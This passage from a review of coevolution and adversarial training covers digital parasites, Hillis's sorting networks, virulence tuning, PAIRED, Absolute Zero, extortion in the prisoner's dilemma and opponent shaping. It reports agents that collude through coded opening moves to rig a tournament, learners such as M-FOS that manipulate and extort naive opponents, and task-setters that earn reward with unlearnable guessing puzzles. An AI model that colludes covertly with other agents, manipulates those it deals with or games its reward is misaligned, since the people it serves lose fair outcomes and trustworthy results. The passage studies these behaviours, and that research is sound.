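The family trees from the 2014 experiment also show how long different lineages coexisted. In populations with parasites, the most recent common ancestor of all the surviving hosts typically lived 3% of the way into the run. Without parasites, it lived about 70% of the way in, because a single lineage had repeatedly replaced the others. Zaman (2014), in *Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems*, also examined which parasites could infect which hosts. The pattern was nested, meaning that the more general parasites also tended to infect the hosts of specialised ones. One would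 expect this if parasites often gain new functions without losing old ones.

### When parasites do not raise complexity

In later experiments, parasites didn't always have these effects. Acosta and Zaman (2022), in *Ecological Opportunity and Necessity*, changed the number of resources in Avida and the number of functions that hosts could use. They ranked functions by how rarely they evolve, and by this measure parasites raised complexity at every number of resources tested. Parasites increased diversity when there was one resource, made no difference to it when there were four, and reduced it when there were 10 or 20.

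Parasites also died out in 17 of these runs, all with 16 or 20 functions available. The researchers suggest that hosts with so many possible ways to escape can outpace their parasites. They excluded these runs from their diversity and complexity calculations, so those results cover only populations in which parasites survived.

Two studies from 2026 used Symbulation, a separate system with the same nine functions. In *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, Kelley, Hillary and colleagues repeated the original comparison and got a very similar result. EQU evolved in 16 of 50 populations with parasites, while hosts without parasites never got beyond NOT. The hosts with parasites also went through fewer generations, so extra time to evolve does not explain their greater complexity.

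The researchers then increased the rewards for complex functions, making the reward for EQU 16 times that for NOT. All populations, with or without parasites, now reached a complexity of at least 4, so parasites made no clear difference. The parasites died out in 36 of the 50 runs. A host that gained a harder function escaped infection and also received a larger reward, so its descendants replaced the vulnerable hosts before the parasites could adapt.

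Kelley and colleagues also tested mutualists, partners that give processor time to a host when the two share a function. The mutualists held back the hosts' complexity. Even when harder functions brought larger rewards, hosts in 48 of 50 populations stayed with the simplest ones, because a host that changed function would lose its partner's help. When the researchers removed the mutualists, complexity rose quickly.

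In *Saved by the Symbiont*, Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues had symbionts affect their hosts only during periodic stress, such as a heatwave. In the parasite experiment, a stress event could kill a host only if it carried a parasite with a matching function, and a parasite that killed its host could produce eight extra offspring. All functions earned the same reward. When stress was frequent, hosts evolved the hardest functions significantly more often than when parasites were harmless. When stress was rare and killed only half of the vulnerable hosts, parasites had no significant effect. In controls, the researchers killed similar numbers of hosts at random, and none of those populations evolved NOR, XOR or EQU, so the effect depends on which hosts die and not just on how many.

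Mutualists in this study protected their hosts from stress. When stress was frequent or severe, the mutualists kept hosts simple, but hosts without mutualists quickly died out.

Hosts in the parasite experiment also returned to simpler functions, which the memory in Avida should prevent. In one run they repeatedly lost XOR, died in greater numbers, and then regained it. This was probably because each program could use only one type of function in its lifetime, so no single parasite could infect several kinds of host. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the population as a whole still kept some memory, because a few parasites with older functions usually survived. Programs in the main experiments by Kelley and colleagues were also limited to one type of function, yet EQU evolved there about as often as in Avida. Hosts can therefore reach high complexity without parasites that each infect many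 kinds of host, although such parasites may help them stay complex.

### From Avida to other systems

In both Avida and Symbulation, parasites infect hosts through shared functions, so their agreement is only weak evidence about systems with other rules. The effect may also depend on some functions being much harder to find than others. In *Architecture of the Genotype-Phenotype Map and the Coevolution of Complexity*, Kumawat and Zaman simulated populations in which some traits could arise from many different genomes and others from only a few. Parasites raised complexity more when this imbalance was greater. If all traits were equally easy to find, hosts could escape parasites without moving to rarer traits.

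A model with different rules gives some independent support. In *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, Seoane and Solé (2019) describe hosts that survive by predicting a string of bits, and parasites that survive by predicting their hosts. A host of size n guesses n bits, pays c for each guess and earns r for each correct one. If it guesses a fraction p correctly, and its parasite of size m guesses a fraction q of the host's bits correctly and takes s for each, the host gains

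n(pr − c) − mqs

Larger hosts predict their environment better and are harder for a parasite to predict, but they need more reward to reproduce. Adding even a parasite of size 1 made the surviving hosts considerably larger on average. It also wiped out whole populations in environments where hosts could survive without parasites. When parasites could evolve too, both sides sometimes grew steadily with no sign of slowing down. In other runs complexity collapsed, leaving complex hosts with simple parasites, and this state could last for hundreds of generations before it ended.

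Experiments with living organisms provide related evidence, though some of it concerns the parasite's evolution rather than the host's. *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* examined six intermediate virus types from the evolution of an ability to enter bacteria through a new receptor. Four of them had a greater advantage over the ancestral virus on bacteria that had coevolved with the virus than on the original bacteria. Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022) also argue, in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, that coevolution helps new abilities evolve by changing which mutations are advantageous.

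Seoane and Solé suggest, without testing it, that their model might apply to companies that profit from each other's ideas, traders who anticipate each other's moves, and machine learning. Their machine learning example is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one producing fake data and the other trying to detect it. They point out that such networks have a fixed complexity, unlike the hosts and parasites in their model.

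## Sorting networks: parasites as test cases, and how harsh they should be

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used parasites on an engineering problem, designing short sorting networks, more than twenty years before the Avida experiments. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers at two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The list is the same whatever the numbers are, so engineers can build it directly into a circuit.

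Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, gives an example with five comparisons, which can sort any four numbers. Starting from 4, 9, 8, 2, it works like this:

| Positions compared | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 4, 8, 9, 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 2, 8, 9, 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 2, 8, 9, 4 (no swap needed) |
| 3 and 4 | 2, 8, 4, 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 2, 4, 8, 9 |

Shorter networks are cheaper to build and faster to run, but nobody knows a simple method for finding the shortest one. For 16 inputs, Bose and Nelson found a network of 65 comparisons in 1962 and conjectured that it was the shortest possible. Others found networks of 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969, and later that year Green found one of 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote. Checking a network is much easier than finding one. A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort anything, so 2^16 = 65,536 tests are enough for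 16 inputs.

### Evolving the tests along with the networks

Hillis first evolved networks without parasites. The population had 65,536 networks on a grid, each with 60 to 120 comparisons. A network's score was the share of randomly sampled test lists that it sorted correctly, and the better half of the population bred with nearby partners. The best network from these runs had 65 comparisons, the same as Bose and Nelson's.

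Hillis noticed that the population tended to get stuck. A few reasonable solutions took over large areas of the grid, and improving on them usually meant making them worse first. Most of the testing was also wasted, because after a few generations nearly all the networks could sort nearly all the test lists, and their scores barely distinguished better networks from worse ones.

To fix both problems, Hillis let the tests evolve too. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists. It shared a grid square with one network and scored a point for every list the network failed to sort. These parasites are closer to exploiters than to the parasites in Tierra, because they take no memory or processor time from the network and succeed by finding its mistakes.

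If many networks share a flaw, the test sets that expose it multiply, and the flawed networks lose their advantage. Runs without parasites tended to settle down after a few hundred generations, while the population with parasites was still changing after tens of thousands. Each generation also took less computation with parasites, because a few well-targeted lists were enough to test a network. The best network evolved with parasites had 61 comparisons, four fewer than the best without them and one more than Green's.

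Hillis reports that runs with parasites gave consistently better and faster results than runs without them, but gives a size only for the best network from each method and doesn't say how many runs each one had. Evolution also had a good start, because all the initial networks contained the 32 comparisons with which most of the best known networks begin. It had to find only the other 29, compared with 28 in Green's network. Since the encoding didn't allow fewer than 60 comparisons, Hillis could at best have tied with Green.

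### How this kind of training fails

If the test lists become so hard that no network can sort any of them, all the networks score zero and all the parasites get full marks, so selection can't favor any individual in either population. Both populations then change at random, and good solutions tend to decay. Cartlidge and Bullock's *Caring versus Sharing* calls this disengagement. It is most likely when one side has the easier job, as the parasites do at the start, because finding a list that defeats a poor network is much easier than building a good network.

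Selection pushes the parasites towards disengagement. The most useful parasite is one that beats some networks and loses to others, because it shows which networks are better. But it scores lower than a parasite that beats them all, so it leaves fewer offspring, and useful parasites become rare when the networks most need them.

Cycling is another danger, as in simple self-play, because parasites can return to old tests that the networks can no longer pass.

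It can also be hard to tell whether either side is improving, because their scores against each other stay flat if both improve at the same rate or both get worse at the same rate. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) therefore separates local progress, which is improvement against current opponents, from historical progress against all past opponents and global progress against all possible ones. Sorting networks are unusual because a researcher can measure their global progress directly, by running them on every sequence of 0s and 1s, while no comparable test exists for a StarCraft player.

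Rosin and Belew's hall of fame, from 1997, was an early remedy for cycling. In every generation, the best individual from each population goes into the hall, and later individuals compete against samples of both the hall and their current opponents. A network that can no longer sort an old list therefore scores lower when that list is drawn from the hall.

The hall of fame encourages historical progress, but Cartlidge points out that it also grows without limit. If training draws opponents at random from a combined pool of 1,000 hall members and 50 current individuals, fewer than 5% of the opponents are current. Training then becomes much like evolution against a fixed set of tests, which is where Hillis originally got stuck. A later version by Olsson keeps the hall small by admitting only individuals that beat every current opponent and every member of the opposing hall.

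### Rewarding parasites for winning less often

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy for disengagement comes from biology. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits, it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Over the following years the virus became milder. The strains that spread best were of intermediate severity, because a rabbit that dies quickly gives mosquitoes little time to pick up the virus, and a rabbit with a very mild infection has few open sores for them to bite.

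Parasites in evolutionary computing usually have no such limit, since their reward keeps rising with every host they beat. Cartlidge and Bullock changed this with a formula for a parasite's fitness, which determines how likely it is to reproduce:

f = 2x/v − x²/v²

Here x is the parasite's relative score, which is its score divided by the best score any parasite achieved in that generation. The designer chooses the virulence v, a number between 0.5 and 1. The formula equals 1 − (1 − x/v)², so fitness peaks at 1 when x equals v.

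| Relative score x | Fitness at v = 1 | Fitness at v = 0.75 | Fitness at v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At v = 1 the formula becomes 2x − x², which rises over the whole range of x, so the parasite that beats the most hosts is the fittest, as usual. At v = 0.5 it becomes 4x − 4x². The fittest parasite then wins half as often as the top scorer, and the top scorer has a fitness of zero. With v below 0.5, parasites would do best by losing most of their contests.

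Cartlidge and Bullock tested the formula in a simple game. Hosts and parasites are strings of 100 bits, all 0 at first, and in each contest the string with more 1s wins. Each population has 25 members, and each member meets five random opponents. Cartlidge and Bullock gave the parasites an advantage by making mutations produce a 1 three times out of four in parasites, compared with half the time in hosts.

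In a typical run with v = 1, the populations disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations. The hosts drifted back to about 50% 1s and the parasites to about 75%, which is what mutation alone would produce. When the researchers replayed the run from the same random seed and lowered v to 0.75 at generation 250, the second disengagement didn't happen. With v = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout.

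Cartlidge then gave the parasites a stronger advantage, with nine mutations in ten producing a 1. At v = 1 the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered. Lowering v after that made no difference, so reduced virulence can prevent disengagement but can't end it. When every parasite wins every contest, they all have a relative score of 1, and the formula gives them the same fitness whatever v is.

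Reducing virulence also has a drawback, because learners improve more against harsher opponents as long as they can still beat some of them. To measure this effect, Cartlidge had a single population compete against itself, which keeps it engaged at any virulence. Over 30 runs at each setting, the strings reached an average of 99.1% 1s at v = 1, 94.8% at v = 0.75 and 75.1% at v = 0.5.

Opponents that can never be beaten are worse for a learner than random ones. Hosts that faced freshly generated random strings reached about 60% 1s, because a few of the strings happened to be at the right level. Disengaged hosts stayed at about 50%.

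### Back to sorting networks

Cartlidge tested whether these results held beyond counting 1s by returning to a version of Hillis's problem, with 13 inputs and networks of 45 comparisons. Each parasite had 40 test lists, and population sizes ranged from 25 to 225. Cartlidge measured the share of all possible inputs that the best network could sort.

When any network could meet any parasite, virulences of 0.5 and 0.75 gave significantly better networks than a virulence of 1, especially in small populations. At a virulence of 1, the evolving parasites did no better than random tests until the population reached 100. The gap narrowed as populations grew. This would be expected if lower virulence helped by preventing disengagement, because a larger population is more likely to contain an opponent at the right level.

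On a grid like Hillis's, however, the lower virulences worked better at every population size. The same families of networks and parasites kept meeting, so the parasites could specialise in their neighbours' weaknesses. Hillis did well with fully virulent parasites, but he had about 300 times as many networks as Cartlidge's largest population. These experiments don't show whether milder parasites would have helped at that scale, and Cartlidge calls the results only suggestive.

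Cartlidge and Bullock designed a matching game to test whether reduced virulence just keeps the population varied, which simpler methods can do. A host can specialise in matching a parasite's 1s or its 0s, or try to do some of both. The parasite's own mix of bits makes one kind of contest more likely than the other. At v = 1, the hosts swung back and forth between the two specialities. The researchers then tried resource sharing, a standard method in which the hosts that beat a parasite share the credit for it. This kept the population varied by dividing the hosts into two groups of specialists, neither of which could win the other kind of contest. Lowering v to 0.5 instead produced generalists that could win some contests of both kinds.

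The best virulence may change during a run. Cartlidge tried raising v when the members of a population had many different scores and lowering it when they had few. In the population that competed against itself, one version of this rule reached 99.2% 1s, about as good as constant full virulence. On sorting networks it did no better than a fixed v of 0.5 or 0.75. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) describes a later method that learns how to adjust v, which beat fixed reduced virulence on sorting networks and in mazes.

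Designers of other systems face the same choice. AlphaStar's developers adjusted how often an agent met each opponent based on how likely the agent was to win. Anyone who trains a language model against simulated attackers must decide how much to reward an attacker for complete success.

### Task-setters that make impossible tasks

Disengagement can also occur when one neural network sets tasks for another. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues studied this with mazes in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). The task-setter places the start, the goal and the walls, and the solver, which sees only the area around itself, has to find the goal. If the task-setter earns a reward whenever the solver fails, it can wall off the goal. The solver then gets the same score whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

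Their method, PAIRED, adds a second solver on the task-setter's side. Both solvers attempt the same maze, and the task-setter's reward is the regret:

regret = second solver's score − main solver's score

A maze with no route to the goal gives both solvers zero, so the regret is zero. The regret is also zero if both solve the maze equally well. The task-setter is rewarded only for mazes that the second solver can solve and the main solver can't.

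This also favours the easiest such mazes, if solvers score more for finishing quickly. Suppose the main solver fails on two mazes, and the second solver scores 0.9 on the shorter one and 0.6 on the longer one. The shorter maze gives more regret. Once the main solver learns it, that regret disappears and the task-setter has to find a harder maze, so the difficulty rises with the solver's ability without anyone setting a schedule.

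Cartlidge describes a forerunner of this idea, a 1998 proposal by Ficici and Pollack to reward parasites for being hard for one population of hosts and easy for another. For sorting networks, that would mean rewarding lists that one population can sort and the other can't. Cartlidge considered this complicated, partly because it needs a third population, and wanted a simpler and more versatile method.

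Dennis and colleagues tested the trained solvers on new mazes designed by people. PAIRED's solvers completed the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for solvers trained against a task-setter rewarded for failures and none for solvers trained on random layouts. On the maze called Maze, PAIRED's solvers succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. In a separate experiment, the adversary could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. When the researchers lifted the limits on its strength, an adversary rewarded for failures drove the robot's score to zero and kept it there, while an adversary rewarded for regret kept the task possible.

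In theory, if training reaches an equilibrium in which the task-setter and second solver jointly play a best response, the main solver minimises its worst-case regret. It would then succeed wherever success is possible, provided some policy can do so and success is always clearly better than failure. But training may not reach an equilibrium, and in practice regret also depends on how good the second solver is. A maze that is possible but too hard for both solvers gives the task-setter no reward, just like an impossible one. If the two solvers become equally good at everything, the task-setter loses its training signal.

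### Language models that write their own problems

A single language model can both set tasks and solve them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on programming puzzles, without any problems written by people. In one kind of puzzle, the model writes a short program and an input, then has to predict the output. In the others, it has to find an input that produces a given output, or work out a program from examples. Running the code provides the correct answer, so the task-setter can't gain by supplying a wrong one.

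The solver attempts each puzzle several times. If it always fails or always succeeds, the task-setter's reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed. With eight attempts, the task-setter gets a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times.

This is closely related to PAIRED. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues estimated regret as the second solver's best score over several attempts minus the main solver's average score. If the same model plays both solvers and every attempt scores either 0 or 1, that estimate is exactly the reward in *Absolute Zero*. The solver's best attempt then serves the second solver's purpose, which is to show that the puzzle is possible.

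Zhao and colleagues say that the reward favours puzzles of moderate difficulty, but the formula favours fairly hard ones. If the solver has a probability p of solving a puzzle on each of n independent attempts, the task-setter's expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is greatest when p is about 26% with eight attempts, but about 6% with 64, because even a very hard puzzle is then likely to be solved at least once. So the number of attempts works rather like virulence, and a designer who increases it to get a better estimate of difficulty also makes the task-setter harsher.

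The reward can also be the same for a puzzle the solver is learning and one it is guessing. If a program does a calculation far too long for the solver to follow and then outputs "true" or "false", the solver will be right about half the time by chance. The task-setter then gets a reward of about 0.5, as much as for a puzzle the solver has half mastered. Checking the answer by running the code doesn't help, because the answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues do prompt the model to write puzzles unlike its earlier ones, which may limit how often it repeats this kind of trick.

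Their models did improve on outside tests, so the progress was not only relative. Averaged over mathematics and coding, they scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected. Two models with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on code. Among the models that started out specialised in code, larger ones gained more overall: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

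## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: extortion, and when it spreads

Hillis's parasites gained only when the networks failed, but in many situations both sides can do well together. An agent that exploits others in such a situation has to keep them cooperating. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. These are the usual payoffs, with the row player's first:

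| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player always scores higher by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But two defectors get only 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating, so the game is a social dilemma.

Players who meet repeatedly can respond to each other's past moves. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. As with many strategies in this field, its moves depend only on the last round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. Press and Dyson (2012) prove in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary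 opponent* that an opponent with a longer memory has no advantage in a match against such a strategy.

### How extortion works

Press and Dyson's main discovery was that a player can fix the ratio in which the two players share the gains from cooperation. Call whatever a player earns above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, its surplus. An extortion strategy with factor χ guarantees that over a long game

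own average payoff − 1 = χ × (opponent's average payoff − 1)

whatever the opponent does. With a factor of 3, one such strategy is:

| Last round | Own surplus | Opponent's surplus | Own surplus − 3 × opponent's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
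| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the extortioner's previous move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance of cooperating is 1 − 4/26 = 11/13. The strategy cooperates less when the opponent has more than its allotted share, and more when the opponent has less. Over a long game these adjustments must average zero, because the rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The fourth column must then also average zero, which means the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a general proof along these lines in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

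Against an opponent who always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It earns 3 in those rounds and 5 in the other four, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The opponent earns 3 in the seven rounds and nothing in the others, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The opponent's best response is still to cooperate every time, even though this helps the extortioner more. If the opponent always defected, both would end up with 1. A larger factor would raise the extortioner's best possible payoff towards 4.33, but would leave the opponent with less reason to cooperate.

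Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that learns by making small changes that raise its own score. With a factor of 5, the opponent always ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94, though they did not prove that this must always happen. An opponent who realises that the extortioner can change its strategy may also refuse to cooperate, accepting a loss in the hope of better terms. People did something like this in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, where Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched volunteers with either an extortioner or a generous player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous players did, because people refused to cooperate fully with them. This result may not be general, since Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) report in *Extortion can outperform generosity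 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* that extortioners can earn more than generous players.

### What happens when extortioners meet

If two extortioners with a factor of 3 play each other, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each player earns 1. The two eventually defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again.

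Extortion therefore pays less as it becomes more common. In a large population of constant cooperators, who earn 3 from one another, a rare extortioner earns 3.73 and spreads. If a share x of the population are extortioners, the average payoffs are

extortioner: x + (1 − x) × 41/11

cooperator: x × 21/11 + (1 − x) × 3

Extortioners and cooperators earn the same when x, the share of extortioners, is 4/9. Below that share extortioners earn more, and above it they earn less, so the two types can coexist. At 4/9 everyone earns about 2.52, so even the extortioners earn less than cooperators did before extortion appeared. An extortioner is a parasite in the sense that it depends on other players' cooperation and does badly once too few cooperators are left.

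The mixture does not last if other strategies can enter. When tit-for-tat meets an extortioner, both earn 1, just as two extortioners do. But tit-for-tat players earn 3 from one another, so they can replace the extortioners.

### When extortion spreads

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare newcomer can do better. Extortion fails this test, as Adami and Hintze (2012) point out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. Extortioners earn 1 from one another, while a single player who always cooperates earns 1.91 among them.

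Most of their simulations used a related strategy that fixes the opponent's payoff, in this case at 2. Its opponent was win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and otherwise switches. The payoff-fixing strategy beat Pavlov by about 2.45 to 2 in their matches, but Pavlov drove it to extinction in populations of 1,024 because Pavlov players earned 3 from one another.

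Whether extortion spreads depends heavily on population size. In a population of one extortioner and one cooperator, the extortioner never meets its own kind. It earns more than the cooperator, so the cooperator is likely to copy it. Hilbe and colleagues let mutation produce any strategy based on the previous round and found that evolution favoured extortion only in populations of up to about 10, with the payoffs and selection strength they used.

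In larger populations, extortioners can still help cooperation get started. A population of constant defectors may last a long time because a lone Pavlov player keeps offering cooperation and gets nothing for it. Extortioners earn as much as defectors there, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once defectors are rare, Pavlov outcompetes the extortioners and the population becomes cooperative. Hilbe and colleagues therefore call extortioners catalysts, and tit-for-tat has the same effect.

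Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied what replaces extortion. They considered all the strategies that fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, and simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that started with extortion. The populations evolved towards generous strategies, which measure payoffs from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, instead of 1, the payoff for mutual defection. If cooperation breaks down, a generous player falls further below 3 than its opponent does, so it loses matches to defectors, but it does well with other cooperators. When selection is weak and the population is large, a generous strategy resists every invader only if its shortfall from 3 is at most about twice its opponent's.

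Extortion does better when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners never meet one another. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts playing against symbionts, organisms that live inside them. When both evolved at the same rate, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they soon adapted to cooperate with hosts that extorted them, and in one example the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus. Evolving slowly helped the hosts because they kept extorting instead of switching to plain defection, which would have raised their payoff for a while but removed the symbionts' reason to cooperate.

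Whether extortion survives also depends on how players change their strategies. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed players on networks where they met only their neighbours. Extortion died out when players copied more successful neighbours. It could survive when players instead switched to whatever would earn more against their current neighbours, provided that the temptation to defect was large or some players had many more connections than others.

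### The Southampton team

Extortioners would do much better if they could recognise one another and cooperate. Adami and Hintze calculated that, with this ability, their payoff-fixing strategy would displace constant defectors whenever it started with more than 20% of the population. If the defectors could do the same, the strategy would need to start with more than 69%.

A team from the University of Southampton had already used recognition to win a tournament in 2004, held to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. Entrants could submit more than one program, and the rules introduced noise, so that a program's move occasionally came out wrong. The Southampton team describe their method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007). Each program opened every match with a fixed sequence of moves that served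 as a code. What it did next depended on whom it recognised:

- Ordinary members cooperated with one another.
- When a member met the team's leader, the member kept cooperating while the leader defected, so the leader earned 5 a round and the member nothing.
- Members defected against everyone else, which held down the scores of the leader's rivals.
- The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders.

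The leader had its own code, so an outsider that imitated an ordinary member could not get the leader's privileges. Members also stopped cooperating if a supposed teammate defected too often.

Rogers and colleagues entered four teams of 28 programs, and one of the leaders won, beating the best program from another entrant by 13%. According to a news report of the time, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, only 60 of the 223 entries were from Southampton. By either count, the group supplied at least a quarter of the entries.

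The win is weak evidence of how well the leader played, since it used ordinary tit-for-tat against outsiders. In the researchers' own noisy simulations with 18 standard rivals, the best rival averaged 2.41 points a round when no team was present. With a leader and four members added, that rival's average fell to 2.22, while the leader averaged 2.57. The leader gained points that its teammates gave up, and the rivals lost points because those teammates defected against them. Adding extra copies of Zen would distort a Go rating in a similar way, but the Southampton programs were designed to distort the ranking.

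Princeton CITP's *Tit for Tat*, a commentary on the 2004 results, points out that the average Southampton program scored less than tit-for-tat and that many of the team's sacrificed members finished near the bottom. So the method exploited a tournament that rewarded only the top individual. In the simulations, however, members of the larger teams ranked just below their leader. Noise kept outsiders from maintaining cooperation, but team members still cooperated with one another.

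The organisers allowed groups to enter but limited each institution to 20 programs in 2005. Many others entered teams that year, and a Southampton leader still won the noisy event by 5%. Other researchers proposed removing the lowest scorer after each round-robin, expecting this to eliminate the sacrificed members. But in the noisy simulations, removing the player with the lowest total so far made the team stronger. Teams of three or more won every time, because their members scored well enough to survive while outsiders were eliminated. Counting only the latest round-robin when choosing whom to remove reduced the team's wins to about half.

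This kind of recognition can evolve without anyone designing it. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) evolved strategies to take over populations or resist takeover. Some of the strategies evolved their own opening "handshakes", and those best at resisting invaders used them.

### Learners that steer other learners

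The extortioners described so far follow fixed rules and wait for the opponent to adapt. Opponent shaping instead trains an agent to steer how its opponent learns. The experiments below use a rescaled game in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

A naive learner repeatedly adjusts its policy to raise its own score, as if the other player would stay the same. Two naive learners usually end up defecting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA, in which the agent takes the opponent's next learning step into account. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' policy parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected scores, a naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise

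V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the step a naive opponent would take to improve its own score, and η is the size of the step. This step depends on θ₁, so the LOLA agent can influence it. For instance, if the LOLA agent becomes more likely to reward cooperation, cooperating raises the opponent's score, so the opponent's next step is towards more cooperation.

In these experiments, two naive learners averaged −1.99 each. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners playing each other, though the LOLA agent gained more. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each, mostly by playing something like tit-for-tat. An agent that anticipated LOLA's own learning step gained nothing, which Foerster and colleagues took as a sign that LOLA was hard to exploit. But they tested only methods that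 follow local gradients, and warned that a broader search might find a way to exploit it.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found one. LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and needs to know the opponent's learning rule. Their method, M-FOS, treats a whole repeated game as a single move in a larger game:

1. The M-FOS agent looks at both players' current policies and chooses its own next policy.
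2. The two play a repeated game, and the opponent learns from it in its usual way.
3. This happens 100 times, and training rewards the M-FOS agent for its total score.

The M-FOS agent can therefore accept a loss now to change what the opponent does much later. Against a naive learner, it averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14. A fixed extortioner could not push its victim that low, because the victim can always get at least −2 by defecting. The M-FOS agent did so by playing tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then alternating between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, so the learner was always adapting to a policy the agent had already dropped.

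This trick could not work against an opponent that calculated its best response to each new policy in advance. Against that opponent, the M-FOS agent settled on something close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had not expected training to rediscover a strategy that theorists had identified only recently.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which searches by mutation and selection. When they trained it by reinforcement learning, both sides averaged about −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

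When two agents try to shape each other, the outcome depends on the game and on their training. Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, again mostly through tit-for-tat. To get this result, Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners and then gradually replaced those opponents with other M-FOS agents, because independent learning in such games is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point.

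LOLA agents did far worse in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1, but if both go straight, each gets −100. A LOLA agent tends to go straight early to teach its opponent to swerve. This earned 0.94 on average against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape a naive opponent without adapting in return.

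Mutual extortion can also lead to cooperation if the extortioners keep learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) first trained agents against a varied pool of simple opponents, which taught them to adapt within a single game. This made them open to extortion, and other agents learned to extort them. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Press and Dyson's fixed extortioners, by contrast, keep defecting against each other.

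LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, as Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They use Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that needs less computation, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses another, ShapeLLM.

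## AlphaStar: exploiters as training partners

In 2019, DeepMind trained exploiters to strengthen the agents they exploited, whereas agents that shape their opponents' learning usually do so for their own gain. Nine of the 12 agents that DeepMind trained together were exploiters. The resulting program, AlphaStar, was the first to reach Grandmaster, the top league of the video game StarCraft II, without any simplification of the game.

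### Why self-play struggles in StarCraft

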